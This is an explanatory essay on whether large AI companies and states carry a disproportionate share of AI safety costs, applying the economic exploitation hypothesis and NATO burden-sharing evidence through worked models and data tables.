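# Do large actors carry a disproportionate share of AI safety costs?

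## The claim and the actors it concerns

The exploitation hypothesis, from the economics of public goods, predicts that when members of a group pay voluntarily for something that benefits them all, the larger members bear a share of the cost above their share of the benefit. Economists first applied it to the NATO military alliance. It can also be applied to AI safety, the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. A few very large companies and states have the money, computers and staff for this work. Everyone else may well rely on them, but that would not show that they pay more than would be expected for their size.

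In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product (GNP, roughly the country's total income) on defence, while Denmark spent 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, the economists Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) observed that one might have expected NATO's European members to devote a larger share of their incomes to the alliance than the United States did, because they were much nearer the front line and less able to defend themselves alone.

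Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that countries pursuing only their own interests would produce the gap, which some people attribute to American moral superiority or to irresponsibility elsewhere. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalled that the two men spent the summer of 1965 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where they were asked to find an argument that would show the allies why they should spend more. They instead explained why the allies spent so little, a result he called "extremely disappointing to our superiors".

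### Public goods, burdens and shares

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they paid for it, and one more member can use it without leaving less for the others. Deterrence of a common enemy comes close. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that once NATO was ready to defend Germany and France, the extra cost of defending Belgium was negligible. It is also hard to leave a country unprotected when it sits behind another member. Many shared things have only one of the two properties. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of ocean fish, which are open to all but run out, and satellite networks, which extra users do not deplete but whose owners can shut users out.

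An actor's spill-in is the benefit it receives from what others have paid for. Harrison (2019), in *The Cold War*, a university lecture on burden-sharing, explains the NATO pattern by saying that smaller countries receive larger spill-ins from their allies and so need to spend less themselves.

An actor's burden is what it gives up to supply the good. For NATO members, that was mostly money. In AI safety, actors give up money, researchers' time and computing capacity, and sometimes accept delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, says countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI capabilities and adopting safety measures that could slow development. Delay does not appear in budgets, so a comparison of spending leaves it out.

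Strictly speaking, an actor carries a disproportionate share of the costs when that share exceeds its share of the benefits. Harrison reproduces an estimate for 1975 in which the United States received 32.0% of NATO's benefits and carried 59.6% of its costs. The cost figure comes from military budgets. The benefit figure averages the American shares of the alliance's population, gross domestic product (GDP) and exposed borders, so a different weighting would change the gap.

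Benefits are hard to observe, so researchers usually use income as a proxy. Suppose two countries have the same tastes and income per head, but one has twice as many people. The larger country gets twice the benefit from each unit of defence. If it also spends twice as much, both countries spend the same percentage of their income on defence, and the sharing is proportionate. If it spends more than that, its percentage is higher and its share of the cost exceeds its share of the benefit. The proxy works as long as benefit is proportional to income. That assumption is debatable for AI safety, because a country with almost no AI industry may be as exposed to a dangerous system as a country with many AI companies.

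### What "large" and "exploitation" mean

In the 1966 model, the larger member is the one that places the higher absolute value on the good, whatever its wealth per head. Denmark and Luxembourg both had a GNP per head of $1,636 in 1964, higher than Germany's or Britain's, but they were small members because their economies were small. Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, defend using total income, arguing that it better captures a country's capacity to provide defence.

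Total income is still only a stand-in for size. If two allies have equal incomes but one worries more about the common enemy, because of its location, ideology or history, the more worried ally is the "larger" one and bears more than its share. This could matter a good deal among AI companies, because a company whose leaders regard advanced AI as very dangerous might be small by revenue but large in the model's sense. Buchholz and Sandler give a three-actor example in which the poorest contributes the most, because it wants the good the most, and the richest contributes nothing.

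"Exploitation" is a technical term for the gap between the larger actor's share of the cost and its share of the benefit, and nobody has to intend it. Olson and Zeckhauser wrote, "No moral conclusions can follow solely from any purely logical model." They added that no one can say how members ought to divide a cost without assuming how income ought to be redistributed among them. They pointed to a Yale thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou, who used Britain's progressive tax rates as his standard of fairness. By that standard, the larger European allies paid too much, the smaller allies paid too little, and the United States, which carried the heaviest burden, paid about the right amount.

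Olson and Zeckhauser also thought moral appeals would not persuade small allies to contribute more, because their low contributions served their national interests and were not a sign of worse morals. They thought American lectures about "fair" shares were likely to be divisive. They preferred to change the incentives, for example through marginal cost sharing, in which every member pays a fixed percentage of the cost of each additional unit of the common good.

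The moral question is harder for AI than it was for NATO in one respect. The threat to NATO came from outside the alliance, whereas much of the risk from AI comes from systems that the large contributors build themselves. Blomquist and colleagues insist that talk of collective responsibility must not diminish the accountability of the leading developers and states. A frontier developer could therefore carry a disproportionate share in the economic sense and still, on some views of responsibility, owe more than it contributes.

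### Companies, states and what they contribute

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many smaller developers train less capable models or adapt models that others have built. Some developers, large and small, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The original developer then has little control over how the model is used, so its safety depends partly on tools and tests that other people supply.

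The United States and China are home to frontier AI developers, while most other countries mainly use systems built elsewhere. Germany and Japan have large economies but much smaller roles in frontier AI, so economic size and AI capacity do not always go together. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some states might act as a "privileged group", Olson's term for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. Such a state may also seek a private benefit, a gain that goes only to the contributor. For instance, it might set safety standards that primarily serve its own interests.

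These companies and states are not an alliance in the ordinary sense, but that hardly matters for the model. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that most alliances may never be written down, because a common danger already gives those who share it a reason to treat each other as allies. Developers face such a danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, through an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of public trust that would follow. But developers also compete, which weakens the comparison with NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that an alliance usually loses when a member drops out, whereas a firm gains when a rival goes bankrupt.

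Writers on AI have mostly used the concept of a public good to argue that the world will do too little safety work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that safety may be underfunded by default. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes actors who benefit when others invest in safety and prefer that others bear the cost, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have weaker incentives to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. These claims are about the total amount of safety work, while the exploitation hypothesis is about how that total is divided among actors. Olson and Zeckhauser treated the undersupply of defence and the uneven division of its burden as separate conclusions. A group can underfund a public good even if every member contributes the same small percentage of its resources. Evidence that the world neglects AI safety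 therefore doesn't show whether large actors bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

Five kinds of contribution are worth counting:

1. Published research, such as methods for understanding or controlling models. Blomquist and colleagues argue that advances of this sort end up influencing practice across the field, even if intellectual property rules hold them back for a time.
2. Testing of models for dangerous abilities and failures. A company that tests its own model protects its sales and reputation, and it also protects outsiders who would otherwise bear the harm.
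3. AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, whatever their official names.
4. Shared risk assessments, of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is itself an example. Any government can read one, including a government that gave nothing towards it.
5. Released tools, such as open-source testing software. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes a similar case for training data that makes models safer: developers have an incentive to let someone else collect it.

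The results of this work can be public, but it requires computing capacity, research funding and specialised staff, which are all scarce. As Blomquist and colleagues note, a researcher or a chip that one project uses is not available to another. This scarcity is why there is a burden to share. The five kinds also have no common unit. A paper cannot be added to a test or an institute, and a company that leads in one kind may lag in another, so the hypothesis has to be tested separately for each.

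### Two testable forms

Loose wording has caused trouble in this field before. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008), a critique of the NATO argument, complained that more than twenty years after Olson and Zeckhauser's article the meaning of the claim that America's allies were "free riders" remained very much in doubt. For AI safety the claim comes in two forms:

- Among AI developers, larger companies devote a larger percentage of their resources to safety than smaller companies do.
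- Among states, larger states devote a larger percentage of their resources to AI safety than smaller states do.

Both follow the pattern of the original NATO test. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked the allies by national income, ranked them again by the percentage of income they spent on defence, and calculated the rank correlation, which measures how closely the two rankings agree on a scale from -1 to 1. A clearly positive correlation supports the hypothesis, one near zero gives it no support, and a clearly negative one means that smaller actors tend to give more for their size. The test is weak when there are few actors. Olson and Zeckhauser needed a correlation of 0.506 for significance when they compared twelve foreign aid donors, and there are not many more frontier developers than that to compare.

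"Resources" could mean revenue, staff or computing capacity for a company, and GDP or AI capacity for a state, and the answer may depend on which measure is used. The contributions also have to be voluntary. If a law requires large developers to test their AI systems and exempts small ones, large developers will spend more on testing because of the law, not because of the incentives in the model.

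Neither form of the claim follows from the fact that the largest actors pay the most in absolute terms. In 1964 Germany's defence budget was about $4.9 billion and Portugal's was about $0.2 billion. Germany spent some 22 times as much, but this was 5.5% of its GNP, while Portugal, which was fighting to keep its colonies, spent 7.7%. The same can happen in AI. A company with a hundred times the revenue of a rival will very likely publish more safety research, run more tests and release more tools. If it does forty times as much, it may well be the largest contributor in the industry, but it does less than half as much as the rival for its size.

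## How the model produces unequal burdens

Olson and Zeckhauser derived the exploitation hypothesis from a model of two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Both pay the same price for a unit of defence, and every unit protects both, whoever bought it. Big Atlantis values defence more than Little Atlantis does. Each extra unit is worth less to each country than the one before, so a country stops buying when the next unit would cost more than it is worth.

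### Big and Little Atlantis

The simplest version of the argument leaves out income effects, so a country's willingness to pay for another unit of defence does not depend on how much it has already spent on defence.

Suppose Big Atlantis would buy 10 units on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 6. If they kept buying these amounts as allies, they would have 16 units, more than either thinks worth the price. Big Atlantis can cut its purchase to 4 and still enjoy 10. But Little Atlantis then needs to buy only 2 to reach the 6 it wants, so Big Atlantis must buy 8 to get back to 10. Since 8 is already more than Little Atlantis wants, Little Atlantis buys nothing and Big Atlantis buys all 10.

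At that point neither country can do better by changing its own purchase, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) expresses the same behaviour as a formula in which each actor contributes the amount it would want alone minus the other's contribution, or zero if that is negative. One actor contributes everything and the other nothing, even when the two are nearly alike. If Little Atlantis wanted 9.9 units, it would still buy none. This is an extreme case of what the dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) called the "exploitation of the great by the small".

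Real allies do not divide their burdens this unequally, and Olson and Zeckhauser thought income effects were probably very important in practice. Governments usually find it hard to raise taxes enough to spend far above the customary level.

### Adding income effects

With income effects, a country that has already given up a lot for defence becomes less willing to give up more. Big Atlantis therefore buys less defence than it otherwise would, and Little Atlantis may buy some too, but the burden is still uneven.

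Suppose Big Atlantis has twice as many people as Little Atlantis, with the same tastes and income per head, and provides twice as much defence, which is its proportionate share. Each person in both countries has then given up the same amount, so one more unit of defence is worth the same to each person and twice as much to Big Atlantis as a whole. But the unit costs the same in both countries. If it is worth exactly its cost to Little Atlantis, it is worth double its cost to Big Atlantis, which will buy more. If it is worth exactly its cost to Big Atlantis, it is worth half its cost to Little Atlantis, which will buy less. In both cases, Big Atlantis ends up providing more than its proportionate share.

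In general, each actor contributes until its marginal benefit (the value to it of one more unit) equals the marginal cost (the price of that unit), ignoring what the unit is worth to everyone else. An actor's reaction function gives the amount it will contribute for every amount the others might contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser derived this function by treating the spill-in, the defence a country receives from its allies' spending, as extra income. A country whose allies provide $5 billion of useful defence is in much the same position as if it were $5 billion richer. It will normally use part of that gain for things other than defence, so it cuts its own defence budget, but by less than $5 billion.

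The equilibrium is the point where every actor is on its own reaction function. If one actor wants far more of the good than the other, the two functions may never cross, in which case the larger actor provides everything. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that under very weak assumptions there is always exactly one equilibrium, so the model gives a definite prediction of how much each actor contributes.

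### A worked example

Suppose an actor has income w, keeps x for itself and contributes g to a public good. Others contribute S, so the total supply is G = g + S, and each unit costs one unit of income. The actor's satisfaction is x^(1−a) × G^a, where a measures how much it cares about the public good. If a = 0.2 and no one else contributes, the actor spends 20% of its income on the good, however large that income is.

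When others contribute too, the actor's best choice satisfies 0.2(w − g) = 0.8(g + S), the condition that marginal benefit equals marginal cost. Solving for g, and ruling out negative contributions, gives the reaction function:

g = max(0, 0.2w − 0.8S)

Each unit that others contribute lowers the actor's own contribution by 0.8, until it reaches zero. Take two actors with incomes of 100 and 90. The larger contributes 20 minus 0.8 times the smaller's contribution, and the smaller contributes 18 minus 0.8 times the larger's. Solving these two equations, the larger contributes about 15.6 and the smaller about 5.6.

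| | Larger actor | Smaller actor |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 90 |
| Contribution if alone | 20 (20% of income) | 18 (20% of income) |
| Contribution together | 15.6 (15.6% of income) | 5.6 (6.2% of income) |
| Left for private use | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Share of joint income | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Share of total cost | 73.7% | 26.3% |

Substituting each contribution into the other actor's reaction function confirms the result. The larger actor gives 20 − 0.8 × 5.56 = 15.56 and the smaller gives 18 − 0.8 × 15.56 = 5.56 (allowing for rounding), so neither has a reason to change its contribution. The larger actor's income is 11% higher, but it contributes 2.8 times as much. Each would have spent the same percentage of its income alone, so the disproportion comes entirely from their responses to each other.

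Buchholz and Sandler prove that, among contributors with the same tastes and unit costs, those with higher incomes contribute a larger percentage of them. Such contributors all keep the same amount for private use, here 84.4, and contribute the rest. In Buchholz and Sandler's example, three actors have incomes of 1, 2 and 3 and care more about the public good than the actors above (in effect, a = 0.5). The three contribute 0%, 17% and 44% of their incomes.

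The actor with 100 therefore ends up no better off than the actor with 90. But a large actor can be "exploited" in this technical sense and still benefit from having a small partner. Alone, the actor with 100 would spend 20 and get 20 units. With the partner, it spends 15.6 and gets 21.1.

When the larger actor has an income of 100, an actor with 80 gives nothing, because 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 20 = 0. Any smaller actor also gives nothing. In this version of the model, the cut-off is (1 − a) times the larger actor's income, so it gets closer to that income as the good takes up less of everyone's budget. If a were 0.02, even an actor with 97 would leave the whole cost to the actor with 100. For a good that costs a small percentage of income, the model therefore predicts that most small actors will contribute nothing. If they do contribute, something outside the basic model is probably at work.

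Redistributing income can also change how the burden is shared without changing the total supply. Bergstrom and his co-authors found that a small redistribution among contributors leaves the total unchanged. If the larger actor gives 5 to the smaller one, both have 95 and contribute 10.6, or 11.1% of their income, so the burden is equal and the total is still 21.1. A bigger transfer can change both who contributes and the total. If the smaller actor instead gives 10 to the larger one, their incomes are 110 and 80, and the larger actor provides 22 units alone.

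### Exceptions to the rule

The result depends on actors cutting their own contributions when others provide more. Olson and Zeckhauser identified an exception in which a country would put every extra dollar of income into defence, and so would not cut its own defence spending when its allies provided more. They called such a good "superior", in a much stricter sense than usual. To meet this definition, a country that already spends 20% of its income on defence would have to raise defence spending by at least 5% when its income rose by 1%.

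They thought defence might come close to this in all-out war or exceptional insecurity. Between 1941 and 1944 the United States kept adding strength to the Allied side, yet Britain maintained or even increased its own war effort. In this exception the burden is no longer divided unevenly, but defence is still undersupplied because each ally ignores what its spending is worth to the others.

Private benefits also weaken the result. A country that builds up its army to fight a colonial war, or because it distrusts an ally, strengthens the alliance too. Its allies' contributions are a poor substitute for that spending, so the country has less reason to cut back. Harrison treats the pure public-good model as a special case because it requires one ally's armed forces to be a perfect substitute for another's.

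The effect can be large. Suppose the actor with an income of 90 would spend 10 anyway, for its own reasons, and that this spending also counted towards the common good. The actor with 100 would then contribute 12. They would be contributing 11.1% and 12.0% of their incomes, so the gap would almost disappear. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that quarrels among allies can make an alliance stronger, because disunity leads to bigger armies even though it worsens coordination. They warned that too much unity "might prove extremely expensive" for the United States.

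In Buchholz and Sandler's version of the model, whether private benefits make the sharing of burdens more even depends on who receives them. Among actors with equal incomes, the one with the greatest private benefit contributes the most, and the others take advantage of its contribution. Private benefits would therefore offset the effect of size if they went mainly to small actors, and add to it if they went mainly to large ones. This makes high contributions to AI safety hard to interpret, because a large company may gain more customers, staff or political influence from its safety work than a small one does. A high contribution from such a company would fit both the exploitation hypothesis and the simpler explanation that safety work is good for its business.

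An actor that pays the full price of each unit it adds stops too early. Under marginal cost sharing, each actor instead pays a fixed share of the price of every unit. If that share matches its share of the marginal benefit, it wants the amount that is best for the group. In the example, the larger actor would pay 52.6% of every unit and the smaller 47.4%. Both would then want 38 units instead of the 21.1 they provide independently, and each would pay 20% of its income. NATO used fixed percentages of this kind for shared pipelines and supply depots.

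Economists call the arrangement a Lindahl equilibrium. In the example, it would leave the smaller actor slightly worse off, because its payment would rise from 5.6 to 18 and the extra supply would not quite make up for the loss. The smaller actor would gain if its income were 95 instead of 90. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, found that everyone does better under such an arrangement than under independent giving if incomes are not too unequal or if there are many countries. Olson and Zeckhauser were right that some reform could leave everyone better off, since independent giving wastes potential gains. But a small actor that does well under the present arrangement may have good reason to refuse this particular reform unless others compensate it.

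Varian described how two actors might reach the efficient amount without negotiating a formula. Each first offers to pay part of the cost of the other's contributions, and then both decide how much to contribute. If the two are equally keen, even a tiny subsidy makes the other actor provide the whole supply, so offering one is cheap and attractive. In his model, which has no income effects, the only equilibrium subsidies are those that produce the efficient amount.

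### Independent decisions and bargaining

The derivation assumes that no actor considers how others will respond to its contribution. This is a strong assumption for a small group. A large ally might threaten to cut its spending unless the others raise theirs, and a large AI company could do the same.

Olson and Zeckhauser replied that such threats are not very credible in an alliance. On the assumptions behind US policy, if the United States had cut its defence spending to nothing, the Soviet Union would have ended American independence, and the United States could not have enjoyed the savings. Treaties weaken the large members' position further because they bind members for years but do not usually specify how to divide the cost. Once the large members have signed, they can no longer threaten to leave a reluctant small member undefended.

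If bargaining does take place, Olson and Zeckhauser expected it to favour the small in most cases, for two reasons that they took from the Princeton professor Klaus Knorr:

- The large ally loses more by withholding its contribution, because it values the good more highly. Its partners know this and can ignore the threat.
- The large ally has less to win. Even if it bargains successfully, it gets only a modest addition from a small partner, whereas a small partner that bargains successfully may get a large addition from a big one.

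Zeckhauser compared the large member's position to jujitsu, in which size can be a disadvantage. His example was Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer in the oil cartel OPEC, which had to cut its output disproportionately to keep the price up for all the members. He acknowledged that the biggest member can press its partners to pay more, and thought this works better when the sums are small and an appeal to fairness is more persuasive.

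Varian's results partly challenge this argument. In his model, the actors decide in turn and the first cannot change its choice. If the two are similar, the first contributes nothing and leaves the cost to the second, even if the first wants the public good more. In the example above, if the actor with 100 could commit to giving nothing, the actor with 90 would contribute 18, or 20% of its income, and the total would fall from 21.1 to 18. The larger actor would be better off, and the smaller one would bear the whole cost, which reverses the usual pattern.

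In one of Varian's examples, however, the actor that values the good more gains by free-riding only if the other values it more than about 37% as highly. Otherwise it pays for everything itself, even when it moves first. Varian also found that when both actors would like to move first and free-ride, the one that values the good less would pay more to do so, because it can rely on a more generous partner. This is consistent with Olson and Zeckhauser's view that small actors usually have the advantage.

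The assumption that actors decide independently therefore seems fairly reasonable when one is far larger than the rest, but less so when they are close in size. By publicly abandoning some kind of safety work, a leading AI developer might well get a rival of similar size to continue it alone. The difference in their spending would then reflect who moved first more than who was larger.

### Unequal concern and unequal costs

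The same formula applies when actors differ in concern rather than income. If both actors have an income of 100, but one has a = 0.2 and the other a = 0.18, the first contributes 16.3% of its income and the second 4.7%. This slight difference in concern has much the same effect as the 10% difference in income.

Income and concern may not be independent. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that people in small countries may be drawn to neutral or pacifist ideas partly because even large sacrifices would have little effect on the balance of power. Large countries, whose efforts can be decisive, keep stressing the urgency of the struggle. If something similar holds for AI, size could partly explain why large developers express alarm and small ones are indifferent, so concern would not be a wholly separate explanation.

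The model also assumes that a unit of the good costs every actor the same. Olson and Zeckhauser accepted that this was unrealistic. Some weapons are much cheaper to produce on a large scale. Ground forces tend to become more expensive as a country calls up more of its population, so a small country can get a fair amount of conventional strength from the first few percent of its income. This keeps small allies' spending above the very low level that the model implies. But Olson and Zeckhauser argued that countries differ so much in what they would pay for an extra unit that differences in cost could hardly cancel out the unequal burdens. They also saw no reason to expect costs to vary systematically with the value a country places on the alliance's forces.

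Buchholz and Sandler show that a poor actor can carry more of the burden than a rich one if it is much more productive. In their example, three actors have the same tastes and incomes of 1, 2 and 3, but the poorest is six times as productive as the richest. The poorest contributes 44% of its income and the richest contributes nothing. When incomes are equal, the more productive actors contribute more and end up worse off than the less productive ones.

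The second reply is the weaker one for AI safety. A company that has built an advanced model already has access to it, the computers to run it and staff who understand it, so it can probably test the model more cheaply than an outsider could. Costs would then be lowest for some of the largest actors, which would increase their share of the work.

An unequal burden might also be a sensible division of labour. *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1967) argued that independent allies produce too little defence and produce it in the wrong places. In an efficient alliance, each member would specialise in what it does relatively well. The United States might supply the missiles, Britain the navy and Turkey the infantry, while members with no advantage in defence would supply the others with ordinary goods in return. By this standard, a large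 developer that does most of the testing may be the right one to do it, and the arrangement is lopsided only if the others give nothing in exchange.

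## What alliance data showed in 1966 and since

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the exploitation hypothesis on NATO, the United Nations and foreign aid. They also examined NATO's shared pipelines and depots, where the allies split costs by agreed percentages and the model predicted a different result. The data mostly supported their predictions. In later decades the link between size and defence spending faded, and the three allies that now spend the largest shares of their incomes on defence are all small.

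### The original tests

Olson and Zeckhauser used 1964 figures for 14 of NATO's 15 members, leaving out Iceland. The rank correlation between an ally's national product and the percentage it spent on defence was 0.490. If size and spending were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation that high less than one time in twenty, the usual standard for statistical significance. Figures for 1960 from another source gave a correlation of 0.635. The larger allies often had higher incomes per head, but Olson and Zeckhauser found that this did not explain the pattern, since richer allies spent, if anything, a slightly smaller percentage on defence.

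The 1964 result depends heavily on two countries. The United States ranked first in both size and spending, and Luxembourg ranked last in both. Without them, the correlation among the other twelve allies falls to 0.19. Much of that weakness comes from Portugal, which was the second-smallest of the 14 but had the second-highest percentage, 7.7%. Leaving out Portugal as well raises the correlation to 0.55.

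Portugal's colonial war in Angola gave it a private reason to spend on its military. In 1960, before the war began, its military budget was about 4.5% of its national income, the ninth-highest share among the 14, and by 1964 it ranked second.

Leaving only Portugal out of the 1964 figures raises the correlation from 0.490 to about 0.73. But Portugal was not the only ally with private reasons to spend. European governments have long argued that much American defence spending serves purposes outside Europe. A consistent adjustment for Portugal's colonial war would also exclude the American forces that did little for NATO, and excluding them would probably lower the correlation.

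The United Nations was harder to test because members do not freely choose their contributions. A committee of experts sets a quota for each member, but some paid less than their quota, so Olson and Zeckhauser compared each member's size with the percentage of its quota that it paid in 1961. The correlation across 97 members was 0.404, and chance would produce a correlation at least that high less than one time in a hundred. They found the result more striking because members that fall behind can lose prestige and membership rights, which gives even a small state a private reason to pay. But they did not report the check on income per head that they had made for NATO, and some small members may have been too poor to pay.

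The evidence on foreign aid was mixed. Wealthy democracies that all want poor countries to develop benefit from one another's aid, so larger donors should tend to give a larger percentage of their incomes. The correlation between donor size and the percentage given was a strong 0.770 in 1960 but 0.439 in 1962, just short of significance for 12 donors. The two datasets valued loans differently, which may explain the drop. Olson and Zeckhauser decided to wait for more research, but they suspected that private benefits were important here too, because many donors concentrated their aid on present or former colonies.

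### The infrastructure reversal

NATO's shared infrastructure provided the most informative test. The allies shared its marginal costs, so the tendency for large members to pay more than their share should have disappeared.

Smaller allies tended to pay a larger percentage of their national income for infrastructure. The correlation between national income and that percentage was −0.538. The table below uses Olson and Zeckhauser's 1960 data to compare six allies' shares of NATO's total income, military spending and infrastructure costs.

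| | Share of income | Share of military spending | Share of infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.0% | 74.2% | 37.0% |
| United Kingdom | 8.8% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Portugal | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Relative to income, Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States for infrastructure but spent much less on its armed forces.

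This comparison of defence and pipeline spending is the strongest evidence for the mechanism because it covers the same countries, in the same year, facing the same enemy. If the United States had spent more on defence because Americans were more generous or more afraid of communism, it should have paid more than its share for pipelines too. In the model, both patterns result from how the allies divided the cost. A correlation between size and military spending alone would have many more possible explanations.

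The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of cost sharing, because the allies' private benefits also differed. The facilities were all in continental Europe, and the host countries earned foreign currency from their construction and eventually owned them. The sums were also small, so a minor ally could gain prestige cheaply by offering to pay more. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged all this. Their model predicts that cost sharing will remove the bias against large members, but explaining why small members paid more requires something else, such as these private benefits.

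The United States, Britain and Canada hosted none of the facilities and were among the four allies that paid the least for their size. Among the other eleven allies, the correlation was −0.28 for infrastructure and 0.15 for military spending. The difference is in the direction the model predicts but is much smaller than in the full sample.

The infrastructure figures also help explain a disagreement at the time. The economists Irving Kravis and Michael Davenport had found little reason to think the United States was paying too much for international cooperation. Olson and Zeckhauser replied that the bodies Kravis and Davenport had examined, including the Universal Postal Union and the UN, usually divided costs by fixed percentages. The 0.770 correlation came from Kravis and Davenport's figures for foreign aid, where donors set their own amounts.

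### Why the pattern weakened

Researchers soon noticed that the NATO result did not last. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) reports that earlier studies all found a significant positive correlation for 1950 to 1966. From 1967 the correlation was no longer significant, except in 1973.

Their explanation was the joint-product model, which Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou proposed in an early form in 1967 and Sandler and Murdoch later developed. In this model, defence spending produces several kinds of benefit at once:

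- Deterrence protects every ally, as in the 1966 model.
- Protection during a war is only partly shared. An army spread along a longer border is thinner at every point, and troops sent to defend one ally are not available to another.
- Some benefits are private. Sandler and Murdoch's examples include Britain's operations against terrorism in Northern Ireland and the Greek and Turkish build-ups over Cyprus.

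An ally can rely less on others, even if it is small, when a larger share of the total benefit comes only from paying for its own forces. Its spending should then depend less on its size and more on what it has to protect.

Sandler and Murdoch linked the change in the data to a change in NATO's strategy. In its early years the alliance depended on the threat of massive American nuclear retaliation, which protected every member. As the Soviet Union built up its nuclear forces, that threat became less believable. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response", a strategy of matching the level of an attack and escalating only if necessary. This required conventional forces, and an ally that neglected its own might invite an attack. The timing fits the joint-product model well, though many other things changed in the late 1960s.

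Oneal (1990), in *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO*, also found that the link had declined to insignificance, but interpreted the decline differently. He attributed it to Greece, Turkey and Portugal spending more for purposes of their own, and to closer cooperation among the other European allies. He thought NATO still produced a relatively pure public good, with the United States as the only member large enough to supply it alone, so he considered a weak correlation compatible with Olson's theory. This position is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a weak correlation would not count against it even though a strong one would support it.

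Sandler and Murdoch repeated the test for each year from 1988 to 1999 and found no significant correlation in any year. They still found none after controlling for income per head and the length of exposed borders. The correlation fell after the Cold War, as the large allies cut their defence spending more than the small ones.

That was the opposite of what the 1966 model predicted. *International Security, Multiple Public Good Provisions, and The Exploitation Hypothesis* (2013) points out that, if defence is a single public good, the smaller country should make the deeper cut as a percentage of GDP when the enemy weakens. The paper instead divides defence into measures that make an attack less likely and measures that limit the damage if one occurs. Its simulations match NATO's record better, but a more complex model will often fit a known history better, and predicting later data would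 be a harder test.

### What the spending ratio leaves out

Nearly all these studies divide military spending by GDP or national product. Oneal noted several objections to this ratio. Some countries get more military strength than others for the same money. Conscripts are paid less than their work is worth, so an ally with a conscript army contributes more than its budget shows. Oneal added 10% to such allies' spending to compensate. Some forces are neither stationed in the North Atlantic region nor intended to defend it. Even so, he cited Klaus Knorr's judgment that the ratio was the "least unsatisfactory" measure.

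The official definition of defence spending also affects the result. NATO (2026) includes military pensions but excludes civil defence and military aid given directly to partner countries. Iceland has no army, so its spending is effectively zero, although its location is valuable to the alliance.

Sandler and Murdoch also compared each ally's share of NATO's military spending with its estimated share of the benefits. They estimated the benefits by averaging each ally's shares of GDP, population and borders, as in the 1975 estimate above. In 1990, France paid 8.45% of the costs and received 6.39% of the benefits, while the Netherlands paid 1.47% and received 1.54%. Across the alliance, the differences between the two sets of shares were not statistically significant in any year of the 1990s.

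This is weaker evidence of fair sharing than it may seem. With only 15 allies for most of the decade, the test could easily miss a real imbalance. It also uses only the rank order of the gaps between costs and benefits, so the result would be the same whether the United States overpaid by 5 percentage points or by 25, as long as every other gap was smaller. Testing whether one very large actor overpays requires a method that takes the amount into account.

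### NATO in 2026

Sandler and Murdoch expected the old pattern to return because NATO was taking up peacekeeping and crisis management, which benefit everyone, and only the largest allies were investing heavily in the ability to send forces abroad. They also calculated that the correlation between size and spending would rise if new members joined and kept spending the same percentage of GDP, especially if those members included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. They thought these three countries had little to offer NATO and were unlikely to join.

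The Baltic states did join NATO, and they now spend a larger share of GDP on defence than any other ally. Bayer (2026), in *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP*, reported NATO's estimates for core defence spending in 2026: 5.33% of GDP for Lithuania, 5.1% for Estonia and 4.92% for Latvia, followed by Poland at 4.68% and Greece at 3.65%. These small states near Russia therefore spend a larger share than the United States, which is at 3.17%, but not all of Russia's neighbours do. In the full list given by *New estimates*, a news summary of the same figures, Norway is level with the United States and Finland is lower, at 2.65%.

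Small allies now appear at both ends of the list. Slovenia is last at 1.61% of GDP, and Luxembourg and North Macedonia are only just above 2%. The big European economies are well below the top, with Germany at 2.69%, Britain at 2.56% and France at 2.22%. Fear of Russia explains much more of this ranking than size does. The Baltic states' spending history supports this. Fox Business' *How much are NATO member countries spending on defense?* reports that Estonia has spent over 2% of GDP since 2015, Latvia since 2018 and Lithuania since 2019. These countries had always been small, but Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014.

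Yet the United States still spends a larger share of its GDP on defence than the other allies do as a group. In 2014 it spent 3.71%, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026), while Europe and Canada spent 1.4% of their combined GDP, according to NATO.

| | United States | Other allies combined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 9.0% | 5.6% | 1.6 |
| 2014 | 3.71% | 1.4% | 2.7 |
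| 2026 (estimate) | 3.17% | 2.53% | 1.3 |

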